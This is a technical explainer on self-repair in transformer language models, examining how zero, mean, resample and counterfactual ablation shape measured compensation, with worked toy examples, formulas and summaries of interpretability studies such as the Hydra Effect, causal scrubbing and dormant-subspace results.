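# Does self-repair in language models depend on zero, mean or resample ablation?

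## What is self-repair, and why might it depend on how a part is removed?

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one part of a language model while it runs and the output changes less than the part's own contribution would suggest, because later parts now contribute something different. Researchers found it through mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer what a trained network computes. The field's standard test for a part's role is ablation, which means replacing the part's output while the model runs and observing how the prediction changes. Self-repair makes the result of that test harder to interpret, and some researchers suspect that the replacement itself helps cause it.

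### From the residual stream to a logit

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers contain several attention heads that run in parallel, each carrying information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain thousands of neurons and process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many interpretability experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

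*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the vector it receives and adding the result to that vector, rather than overwriting it. The running total at one token position is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The outputs of the heads within a layer also add up, so the total can be split further by head. A component is anything that adds its output to the stream, from a whole attention layer down to a single neuron. That output stays in the stream unless a later component adds roughly the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

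After the last layer, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm or, in a simpler form, RMSNorm. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A final function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Studies of self-repair therefore tend to subtract the average logit first, so that a shift common to all tokens is not mistaken for an effect on one of them.

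The additive structure has a convenient consequence. If one fixes the divisor at the value it had in a given run, every step from the stream to a logit is linear, and the logit of any token falls apart into one term per component:

$$\text{logit} = w\cdot C^1 + w\cdot C^2 + \dots + w\cdot C^n + b$$

Here $C^i$ is the output of component $i$, $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix with the fixed normalisation folded in, and $b$ is a constant. A component's direct effect on the token is its term in this sum, $w\cdot C^i$, so a head whose term is 0.5 directly adds 0.5 to that token's logit.

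### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect excludes any effect a component has through other components. A head may add nothing directly to the correct answer's logit and still be indispensable, because a later head depends on what it wrote to the residual stream. Measuring that indirect contribution requires ablating the head and recomputing the layers after it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stated the difference formally in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study that treats the network as a causal graph. Write $Y$ for the logit, $z$ for a component's ordinary output, $z'$ for the replacement and $m$ for the ordinary outputs of all the other components. Then

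$$\text{change through the direct path} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$

where $m'$ stands for what the other components produce once they have had the chance to react to $z'$. Components that come before the ablated one cannot react, so all the difference between $m$ and $m'$ lies downstream. In the first line every other component stays frozen, and the only thing that moves is the component's own term in the sum.

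McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, ablation lowered the predicted token's score by less than the direct effect alone would have. Something later in the network was making up part of the loss. They had expected the total effect to be larger than the direct effect, because removing a useful component takes away its direct contribution and may also break later components that relied on it.

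### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a number that one can compute for a single attention head on a single token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the total effect, the change in the correct token's logit when one ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. The second is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating the head reduces its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. The logit would also fall by 0.5 if nothing else reacted, but it falls by only 0.2. Subtracting the second term from the first gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have restored 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

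In that calculation, the replacement's direct effect is only approximately zero. A vector of zeros has no direct effect, but a head's output on some other text might slightly favour the correct token. If the replacement had a direct effect of 0.1, the head's direct effect would have dropped by only 0.4, and the same fall of 0.2 in the logit would mean a repair of 0.2. Rushing and Nanda found that replacements from unrelated text have a direct effect near zero for most heads, so they often plot the original direct effect instead of the change.

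The result can also be negative, or larger than the loss it is meant to compensate for. The first row of the table is their example, and the numbers in the other rows are invented to show the remaining cases.

| Case | Change in the head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial repair | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| No repair | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Complete repair | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
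| Overcorrection | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Downstream breakage | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Compensation for a head that opposed the correct token | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

In overcorrection, the correct token's logit is higher without the head than with it, even though the head directly favoured that token. In downstream breakage, as one would expect, later components do worse without the head, so the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda do not count breakage as self-repair, although it is calculated with the same formula. The last row does show self-repair, despite its minus sign. A head with a negative direct effect lowers the correct token's logit, so removing the head should raise it. If the logit rises by less than expected, later components have offset part of the change. Interpreting the sign of a self-repair value therefore requires knowing the sign of the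 head's direct effect.

The formula also gives only the net effect of everything that changed after the ablated head, including the final normalisation. Some neurons may restore 0.6 while others remove 0.3, which gives the same result as a single backup head restoring 0.3. The formula also doesn't cover heads that act only through later heads, since they have no direct effect to restore. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study.

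### Why it matters

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences with two names in them. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced the last step to a few heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called name mover heads. When they ablated these heads, other heads began copying the name. They called these backup name movers.

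Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show the size of this distortion in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the competing name by 2.57. Ablating all three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, about a tenth. That figure alone would suggest that the three heads hardly matter, even though they are the ones that help write the answer in the intact model. The eight known backups also look unimportant, because they have not yet taken on the task in the intact model. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on single components of the intact model can fail altogether to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

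It is less clear how much this harms interpretability in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that backups seem to restore only part of the lost effect. If a backup replaces 70% of what a head adds to a logit, ablation still shows the other 30%, which is often large enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so even a sizeable underestimate rarely changes which ones a researcher picks out. But both points hold only on average. If compensation is nearly complete for one head and absent for another, ablation can rank them in the wrong order, and researchers may miss a moderately important component altogether.

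### The worry about the replacement

A component's output is a vector in a sum, so an experimenter who removes it has to put another vector in its place. The usual choices are zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on another randomly drawn input (resample ablation).

Suppose a researcher does this to one name mover head while the model reads the sentence about Mary and John. The components before that head still process the names as usual, but those after it receive a sum in which one term does not fit. The model may never produce that sum on any text, in which case training gave the later components no occasion to learn a sensible response to it. If a later head then raises the right name, it may be acting as a backup, or the effect may be an accident of feeding the network something it never met in training. Rushing and Nanda warn of this.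 They first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, then found that part of the effect came from the final normalisation, which rescales whatever is left in the stream after an ablation. They think other instances may turn out to be equally uninteresting side effects, though they do not claim that all of them will.

The same mismatch can cause damage as well as apparent repair. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's output can hurt a model separately from the loss of information, because the new value can conflict with what the other components carry and make later activations incoherent. An ablation experiment measures the combined effect of both kinds of harm and any compensation for either.

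It is also unclear why a model would have a genuine backup system. McGrath and colleagues observe that such a system protects against the removal of a component, which never happens in use, so it looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would make robustness useful during training. Without a good reason for backups to exist, it is harder to dismiss the suspicion that the experiment creates the effect.

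A newer version of the worry is that the formula can record self-repair even when no backup component has activated. In a case that Rushing and Nanda describe, an early component adds some amount to a logit, and a later one that depends on it subtracts 70% of that amount. Removing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 30% of the early component's direct effect. The formula records the other 70% as self-repair, although the later component is doing what it does in every run, which is to counteract whatever signal reaches it.

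Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what others have called self-repair is of this type. They took four language models that judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried much of the verdict, and gradually shifted the signal in those neurons. Of the 81 later directions they measured (each a neuron or a similarly small unit), 52 contributed less to the verdict as the signal got stronger and more as it got weaker. The change was nearly linear, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. The evidence covers one type of question and one answer position, plus a smaller test on the name task in GPT-2 small, so it is early to call this the general explanation. If they are right, the compensation is real in the sense that it reflects how the intact model works, but its measured size depends on how far the chosen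 replacement moves the signal.

Experiments can test these suspicions by checking whether compensation still appears when the replacement is a real activation that the same component produces on another input. They can also check whether the amount of compensation changes when researchers change the replacement but keep the component, the text and the measure the same.

If self-repair is only a reaction to unnatural vectors, it should disappear or shrink greatly when the vectors are natural. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, it should survive, but its size should vary with the method. Using real activations doesn't fully settle the question, because an activation from one text is still out of place in another. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that activations from another prompt tend to move a model less far from its normal states than zeros or averages do. The choice of method also affects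 how to read the early studies, which used different replacements. Wang and colleagues inserted averages, McGrath and colleagues used activations from other prompts in the same set of factual statements, and Rushing and Nanda mostly used activations from general text. If the method changes the size of the effect, the percentages in these studies do not measure the same quantity.

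## What do zero, mean and resample ablation put in a component's place?

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with its output on one random text. The methods differ only in this replacement, so any disagreement between their results comes from the inserted vector and the texts used to compute it.

### Carrying out an ablation

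Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example, with a sentence about the Louvre as the second text. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits.
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of the chosen component, such as one MLP layer.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, and overwrite the component's output with the saved vector when the computation reaches it.
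4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the first run.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the three runs clean, corrupt and patch. The weights never change. To overwrite a component's output, researchers usually use a hook, a short function that runs when the model reaches a given layer and can return a different output.

Zero ablation needs no second text, so the researcher skips step 2. For mean ablation, the researcher repeats step 2 on many texts and averages the saved vectors. For resample ablation, the researcher chooses the second text at random and repeats steps 2 to 4 with newly chosen texts.

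A component has a separate output at every token position, so the researcher must also choose where to replace it. McGrath and colleagues replaced it only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Later attention heads could therefore still use the component's original output at earlier positions. Replacing the output at every position prevents this, but it requires the two texts to line up. Sentences built from a template line up, so Wang and colleagues could compute a separate average for each position. Texts of unequal length need a rule for matching positions. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for example, copies the saved output only over the positions that both texts have.

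### The three formulas

Write $z(u)$ for the component's output on a text $u$, and $P$ for the reference distribution, the set of texts from which the replacement comes. In the notation of the previous section, where $z'$ is the replacement, McGrath and colleagues' definitions become:

$$\text{zero ablation:}\quad z' = 0$$

$$\text{mean ablation:}\quad z' = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[z(u)]$$

$$\text{resample ablation:}\quad z' = z(u),\quad u\sim P$$

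The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $P$. None of the three replacement values depends on the prompt under test, which is why Li and Janson call such methods total ablations.

Zero is the easiest value to insert, but it is also the hardest to justify because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation of zero has no special meaning to the model. If one coordinate of a head's output is always close to 5, later layers were trained with that 5 in place, and it works like a constant. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

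### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation can use the same texts and still give different answers. Let $Y(x, v)$ be the logit when the model reads prompt $x$ with the component's output set to $v$ and everything after it free to respond. Mean ablation measures

$$Y\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}_{u}[z(u)]\big)$$

while resample ablation, repeated over many draws, measures

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\,Y(x,\ z(u))\,\big]$$

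Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once, while resample ablation runs the model once for each draw and averages the results. The two would give equal results if everything after the component were linear, but attention, MLP layers and the final normalisation are all nonlinear.

Mean and resample ablation can affect later parts of a model differently. Suppose a head outputs −1 on half of all texts and 1 on the other half, and a later part squares that number, so it produces 1 on every text. Mean ablation sets the head's output to 0, so the later part produces 0, which it never does in the intact model. Resample ablation sets the head's output to −1 or 1, so the later part still produces 1.

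This can create or remove apparent self-repair. Suppose the head also adds its output directly to a logit, and the later part subtracts the square of that output from the same logit. On a text where the head outputs 1, the logit is 1 − 1 = 0.

| Replacement | Logit | Change in the logit | Change in the head's direct effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Resample, draw of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
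| Resample, draw of −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Resample, average | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Self-repair appears complete under mean ablation and absent under resample ablation. The later part subtracts 1 from the logit on every ordinary text. It stops only when the head outputs 0, which happens only when the experimenter sets the output to that value.

The two methods agree on the direct effect in this example, and that is true in general. With the final divisor fixed, the direct effect is linear, so the average direct effect of many resampled outputs equals the direct effect of their average. Subtracting one self-repair value from the other therefore leaves

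$$\text{self-repair}_{\text{resample}} - \text{self-repair}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{u}[Y(x, z(u))] - Y(x, \mathbb{E}_{u}[z(u)])$$

When the two methods use the same reference distribution, self-repair differs between them by the same amount as the total effect.

### A mean that no input produces

A mean can also be far from all the values it averages. Suppose a head's output is a point on a circle, and the angle encodes some property of the text. If the outputs are spread evenly around the circle, their mean is its centre. No text produces that point, and it has no angle for a later component to read.

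A component's real outputs might, for example, be spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. If the circle is centred on the origin, the mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation put in the same value. If the centre is at (5, 0) instead, the mean is still at a distance of 1 from every real output, but zero is between 4 and 6 away, which makes it a much stranger value than the mean. A resampled output is on the circle in both cases.

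Resample ablation inserts a more realistic value than mean ablation but tends to move the signal further. On the circle, a resampled point may be on the opposite side, 2 away from the original, while the mean is never more than 1 away. For any component, if prompts and replacements come from the same distribution, the average squared distance from the original output to a resampled one is exactly twice the average squared distance to the mean. This matters if Ahmad and colleagues are right that the amount of compensation depends on how far the signal moves.

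### Why one draw is not enough

A single resampled output can be misleading even when the average over many is sound. For example, without the later part, the head that outputs −1 or 1 might output 1 on a given text. Half of all draws are also 1 and leave the logit unchanged, while the other half are −1 and lower it by 2. The average change is −1, which no single draw produces.

In practice, McGrath and colleagues found that the ablated layer's direct effect varied a great deal between individual replacements but averaged about zero over several, as it should. They used outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation. In the two-valued example, averaging 15 independent draws reduces the typical error from 1 to about 0.26, because the error is divided by the square root of the number of draws.

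The number of draws a study needs depends on its claim. An average over thousands of prompts can be accurate with one draw per prompt, because the errors largely cancel. A claim about a single prompt, such as that a certain head fully repairs the loss there, needs many draws on that prompt.

Researchers who ablate several components at once can take the replacements from one text or from different ones. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of a whole attention layer, they took each replacement from a single prompt, so the heads' contributions were still consistent with each other. Using a separate text for each head would add together real outputs that might never occur together.

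### The reference distribution

The effects of mean and resample ablation depend on the reference distribution, the set of texts that supplies the average or random replacement output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete information that varies across this distribution and keep information that is constant across it. For the task with two names, three choices of reference distribution remove progressively more information.

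| Reference texts | Example | Still in the replacement | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the task | "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" | The sentence pattern, and the fact that one name occurs twice | Which names occur and in what order |
| Altered prompts | "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" | The sentence pattern | Also the fact that one name occurs twice |
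| General text | Any passage | Whatever nearly all text has in common | Also the sentence pattern and the expectation of a name |

Wang and colleagues averaged over altered prompts with three different names. Their replacement therefore contained no information about a repeated name, which the model needs to find the answer, but it still fitted a sentence in which someone gives something to someone. The prompts in McGrath and colleagues' study all stated facts, so their replacements kept whatever the model computes for any factual statement, while Rushing and Nanda's replacements from general text did not.

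Miller and colleagues demonstrate the rule on a tiny transformer whose workings they knew exactly, because the tool Tracr had compiled it from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections serves only to carry each token's position to an attention head. The third token is third in every text, so resampling replaces the position information with an identical copy and changes nothing. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the model fails. Whether the connection "matters" therefore depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

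The same reasoning applies to self-repair. If a replacement still contains most of the information a later component relied on, that component has little change to respond to. One experiment may find little self-repair with replacements based on a narrow reference distribution, and another may find a lot with replacements based on general text. Both results may be correct, because the first experiment removed less information.

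Small reference sets also cause a problem for mean ablation. Wang and colleagues used about seven altered prompts per sentence template, so the mean still contains about a seventh of whatever is peculiar to each output. Miller and colleagues repeated a test of Wang and colleagues' explanation of the task, mean-ablating everything the explanation leaves out. The explanation scored better as they averaged over more altered prompts.

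McGrath and colleagues note that in resample ablation, too, the replacement's own direct effect is negligible only if the source texts are well chosen. If the prompt asks which sport a baseball player plays, an output from a prompt about another baseball player would still promote "baseball", so the ablation would remove very little.

### Counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise

Counterfactual ablation replaces the random text with one matched to the prompt:

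$$z' = z(\pi(x))$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is a version of prompt $x$ that differs only in the information under study, as in the swap between the Colosseum and the Louvre. Many papers call this method resample ablation too, or activation patching, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the source text was random or matched.

Matching lets the researcher choose what to remove. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda swap "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that only represent that the answer is a country. They recommend small differences for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming an explanation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the altered input largely defines the task. Replacing one of two names in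 a prompt with a random name tests how the model prefers the right name to the random one, which is narrower than testing how it produces the right name.

Li and Janson identify two problems with counterfactual ablation. Each task needs a suitable match, and for some tasks there may be none. The replacement also depends on the prompt and can reveal useful information about it, so they class the method as partial.

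Gaussian noise is partial too. The researcher adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and takes the component's output on the disturbed prompt:

$$z' = z(x + \epsilon),\quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The result depends heavily on $\sigma$, the size of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that at a noise level just below the original work's, the model can still find the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise, and present tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make the model behave abnormally.

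With matched prompts, researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by inserting an output from the intact run into a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda show why this helps when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, as with a head and a perfect backup. Corrupting one component in the intact run does not change the answer because the other still works, but restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. The reverse experiment can therefore reveal a component that ablation would miss, although it does not measure how the model responds to losing a component.

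### The case for resampling

The main argument for resample ablation comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing is the organisation's method for testing an explanation of how a model works. The researcher replaces every activation that should not matter under the explanation with one from another input, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

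Chan and colleagues suggest that a module, or part of a model, does not matter for a behaviour if the behaviour does not depend on which of the module's outputs goes with which input. The behaviour may still depend on the usual range and pattern of those outputs, so replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck it in real models. The direct test is to replace the module's output with its output on a random other input. This keeps all the usual properties of the output and removes only its link to the current input.

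*Causal Scrubbing* argues that zero and mean ablation test a different claim from resample ablation, namely that the module could be deleted or replaced with a constant. Its appendix gives three objections to these methods. One is that both take the model outside its normal range of activations in an unprincipled way, since zero is arbitrary and the mean may be far from any real output. For example, if the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre.

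An ablation's effect on performance can also be accidental. Suppose a model that predicts numbers happens to give larger answers when a module's output is set to its mean, a value the module never produces in ordinary use. On data where the model usually guesses too high, mean ablation increases the errors, so the module looks useful. Where the model usually guesses too low, the ablation reduces the errors and the module looks harmful, though it may be irrelevant in both cases.

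These arguments use invented cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They also assume that the researcher wants to know what information a module supplies. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation for broader questions, such as why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation to explain how it picks the right name.

The remaining objection is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues give the example of a model trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, a third module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, both zero ablation and mean ablation trigger M3, so performance barely falls and M2 seems unimportant. A resampled output does not trigger M3, because M2 still appears to be working.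 The model therefore uses the wrong value and does significantly worse.

Chan and colleagues call this example somewhat unrealistic, but use it to argue that resampling gives a truer picture of what M2 does. However, M3 is a genuine backup that training produced, and resample ablation would not reveal it. So compensation that appears with zeros and disappears with real activations may come from a backup that responds to a missing signal but not to a wrong one. It is not necessarily an accident of an unnatural input.

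## Can an unnatural activation cause compensation that ordinary inputs would not?

An unnatural activation can in principle cause compensation that ordinary inputs would not, and it is easy to design a small network in which this happens. The evidence from real language models is less direct. Researchers have changed a model's output through a route that ordinary inputs seem to leave unused, but they used a more selective intervention than ablating a whole component. How far the concern applies to self-repair depends on what is unnatural about the replacement activation.

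### Two senses of off-distribution

An ablation may insert a value that the component never outputs on any text. Or it may insert a value that the component outputs on some texts, but never together with what the other components output on the current prompt.

Zero ablation usually makes both a component's output and the combination of that output with the run's other activations unnatural. McGrath and colleagues note that zeros are typically off-distribution unless the model was trained with some form of layer dropout, which switches off whole layers at random. If a component never outputs zeros, it also never outputs them alongside those other activations.

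Resample ablation always passes the first test, because the inserted activation comes from a real run. According to McGrath and colleagues, this also makes it more likely to preserve the extreme values that a few coordinates take in large models. But resampling can still fail the second test. For example, if a name mover head's output on a passage about tax law is inserted into a run on a sentence about Mary and John, no text produces that output together with everything the other heads compute.

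*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining coordinates from different natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at the right edge and another at the top. Taking the first coordinate from the right-hand point and the second from the top point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. A more general version of the proof covers every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which the coordinates vary independently.

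A model computes all its components' outputs from the same text, so those outputs do not vary independently. Li and Janson point out that one can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination of values that would almost never occur naturally.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure how much a model depends on each of its inputs. One remedy is to replace an input only with values that could occur given the other inputs. Inside a network, a value drawn this way would be nearly the same as the original, so the ablation would remove almost no information. An ablation that removes much information is therefore almost certain to be off-distribution in the second sense, and how later components respond to the mismatch matters more than whether there is one.

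### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the original output carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from information that the replacement adds, and it takes two forms:

- **False information.** The replacement makes the model process the input as if it were a different one.
- **Conflicting information.** The replacement contradicts what the other components still carry, so the model processes the input in a way that it never processed any training input.

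Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output on the sentence about Mary and John with its output on a sentence about Alice and Bob. This deletes the head's support for "Mary" and may also add false information by promoting "Alice". The remaining heads still carry Mary and John, so later layers may receive evidence for a name that isn't in the text alongside evidence for the names that are.

Spoofing is different from being off-distribution. Li and Janson note that a replacement causes no spoofing if later computation treats it as equivalent to the original, even if that combination of activations never occurs in practice. False information can also do harm when every activation is natural. For example, replacing everything the later layers receive with what they receive on another prompt would leave their activations natural, but the model would answer the wrong prompt.

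Li and Janson use the distinction to explain damage, and their measurements suggest that spoofing causes most of the damage in the standard methods. The distinction is also useful for compensation, since a later component might respond to missing information, as expected of a backup, to a false signal, or to a conflict between signals. The self-repair formula adds these responses together.

Training with dropout would remove some of the ambiguity. The model learns to treat a zero output as carrying no information, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. But Li and Janson also expect such training to give the model more backups, by spreading the same computation over many components in case any of them is dropped.

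### Erasure and repair in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show that two different mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation. An input $u$ sets a component's output $x$, so that $x = u$ in an ordinary run. The final output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ stands for everything later in the network that can respond. They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged if an experimenter set $x$ to 0, and give two answers:

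$$\text{erasure:}\quad f(x,u) = -x$$

$$\text{self-repair:}\quad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $u = 3$, the output with erasure is 3 − 3 = 0 in an ordinary run and 0 + 0 = 0 after the ablation. With the self-repair function, it is 3 + 0 = 3 in an ordinary run and 0 + 3 = 3 after the ablation. In both cases the component's direct effect drops by 3 and the output does not change, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives complete self-repair of 3.

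The erasure function needs only $x$ and operates in every run. The self-repair function needs to get $u$ from somewhere other than $x$ and detect that $x$ does not match $u$. Its second branch never operates on an ordinary input.

The self-repair function restores the output exactly only when the replacement is zero. If the experimenter inserts 1 instead, $x$ still differs from $u$, so $f$ adds 3 and the output rises to 4. The component's direct effect falls by 2, but the compensation is 3. With erasure, the output stays at 0 for any replacement. A backup that supplies a fixed answer whenever something is wrong can therefore appear to compensate perfectly under zero ablation but overcorrect for a particular resampled value. The errors would cancel over many draws if the resampled direct effects averaged zero, as they roughly did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

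### Three later parts, three replacements

An invented example shows what each ablation method can detect. A component adds its output $x$ directly to a logit. It outputs 1 on half of all texts and 3 on the other half, so its mean is 2. The present input needs 3. Consider three possible later parts, one at a time:

- The cancelling part subtracts 70% of $x$ from the logit.
- The threshold part adds 2 to the logit, but only if $x$ is below 1.
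- The mismatch part adds 1.4 whenever $x$ does not fit the input.

In the intact run, the cancelling part contributes −2.1 and the other two contribute nothing. The table gives each part's compensation, which is the change in its contribution after the ablation.

| | Zero ablation ($x = 0$) | Mean ablation ($x = 2$) | Resample ablation ($x = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect lost | 3 | 1 | 2 |
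| Compensation from the cancelling part | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Compensation from the threshold part | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation from the mismatch part | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The cancelling part works as Ahmad and colleagues describe and makes up 70% of the loss under every ablation method. The amounts differ only because the replacements move $x$ by different distances.

Only zero ablation triggers the threshold part, because the component never outputs less than 1. A researcher who used zero ablation alone would find that the model repairs two thirds of the loss. This compensation does not appear under resample ablation, which substitutes a real output. Mean ablation agrees with resample ablation here, but it would not if the part responded to values near 2, which the component also never outputs.

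Resample ablation cannot show whether the mismatch part is a real backup. The inserted 1 is a real output, but it conflicts with an input for which the output should be 3, and the part responds to that conflict. A real backup might work out the answer from the rest of the prompt whenever the first component fails, and contribute the same 1.4. The mismatch part could also push the logit in the right direction by accident, and the three numbers would be the same.

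More draws would not separate the cancelling part from the mismatch part. Half of the draws are 3, which changes nothing, so the average compensation is 0.7 for each part. Comparing ablation methods does separate them, because only the cancelling part's compensation grows with the distance that $x$ moves. But distinguishing an accidental response to a mismatch from a backup requires evidence from outside the ablation experiment. For example, researchers could look for ordinary texts on which the component makes a mistake without being ablated, and check whether the later part corrects it.

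### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, provide some evidence that an intervention can create a route to the output that ordinary runs do not use. They replaced only an activation's component along one direction with its value from another prompt, rather than replacing whole outputs.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden units:

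$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is 0 on every input, although the output would count any other value twice. The third carries the signal. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on $x$ and replaces the value along the diagonal between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with its value from a run on $x'$. The hidden units become

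$$h = \left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $x'$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the hidden units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher might conclude that the diagonal carries the number to the output. But the third unit, which does so in every ordinary run, still holds 1. The other 4 comes from the second unit, which ordinary inputs never activate.

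Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if setting it to values from ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output substantially. Resampling a dormant direction on its own will therefore rarely activate it. In the example, the intervention activates the direction by combining one part of a natural vector with parts of another.

They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. Some heads pass on a signal about which name came first, and the name mover heads use it to pick the right name. An MLP layer sits between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched this layer's hidden activations for a direction that seemed to carry the position signal, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by optimising the effect of replacing the value along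 it. They measured how far each replacement reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, as a share of the original lead.

| What they replaced in the MLP layer | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 0% |
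| The layer's whole hidden activation | −8% |

Most of the effect depends on combining a part that varies with the position of the names but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but hardly varies. The search has many dimensions from which to draw the first part, because the layer turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, and so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the layer learned.

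The same method can also find a direction that the model does use. Replacing one direction in the residual stream after this layer reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Replacing only the part of that direction that the name movers can read still reduced the lead by 127.5%.

The most relevant result for self-repair is the −8% for the whole hidden activation, because that intervention is the closest to ordinary component ablation. It did not reproduce the effect. Makelov and colleagues explain that replacing the whole activation cannot separate two directions within a component whose effects normally cancel. It may still separate two components. If one head promotes a name and another suppresses it, ablating only one of them gives later layers an unbalanced sum, and the experiment does not rule out a dormant response to that.

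Makelov and colleagues did not investigate this possibility. They mention backup components but treat them as outside the scope of their discussion, and they do not measure self-repair in the main text.

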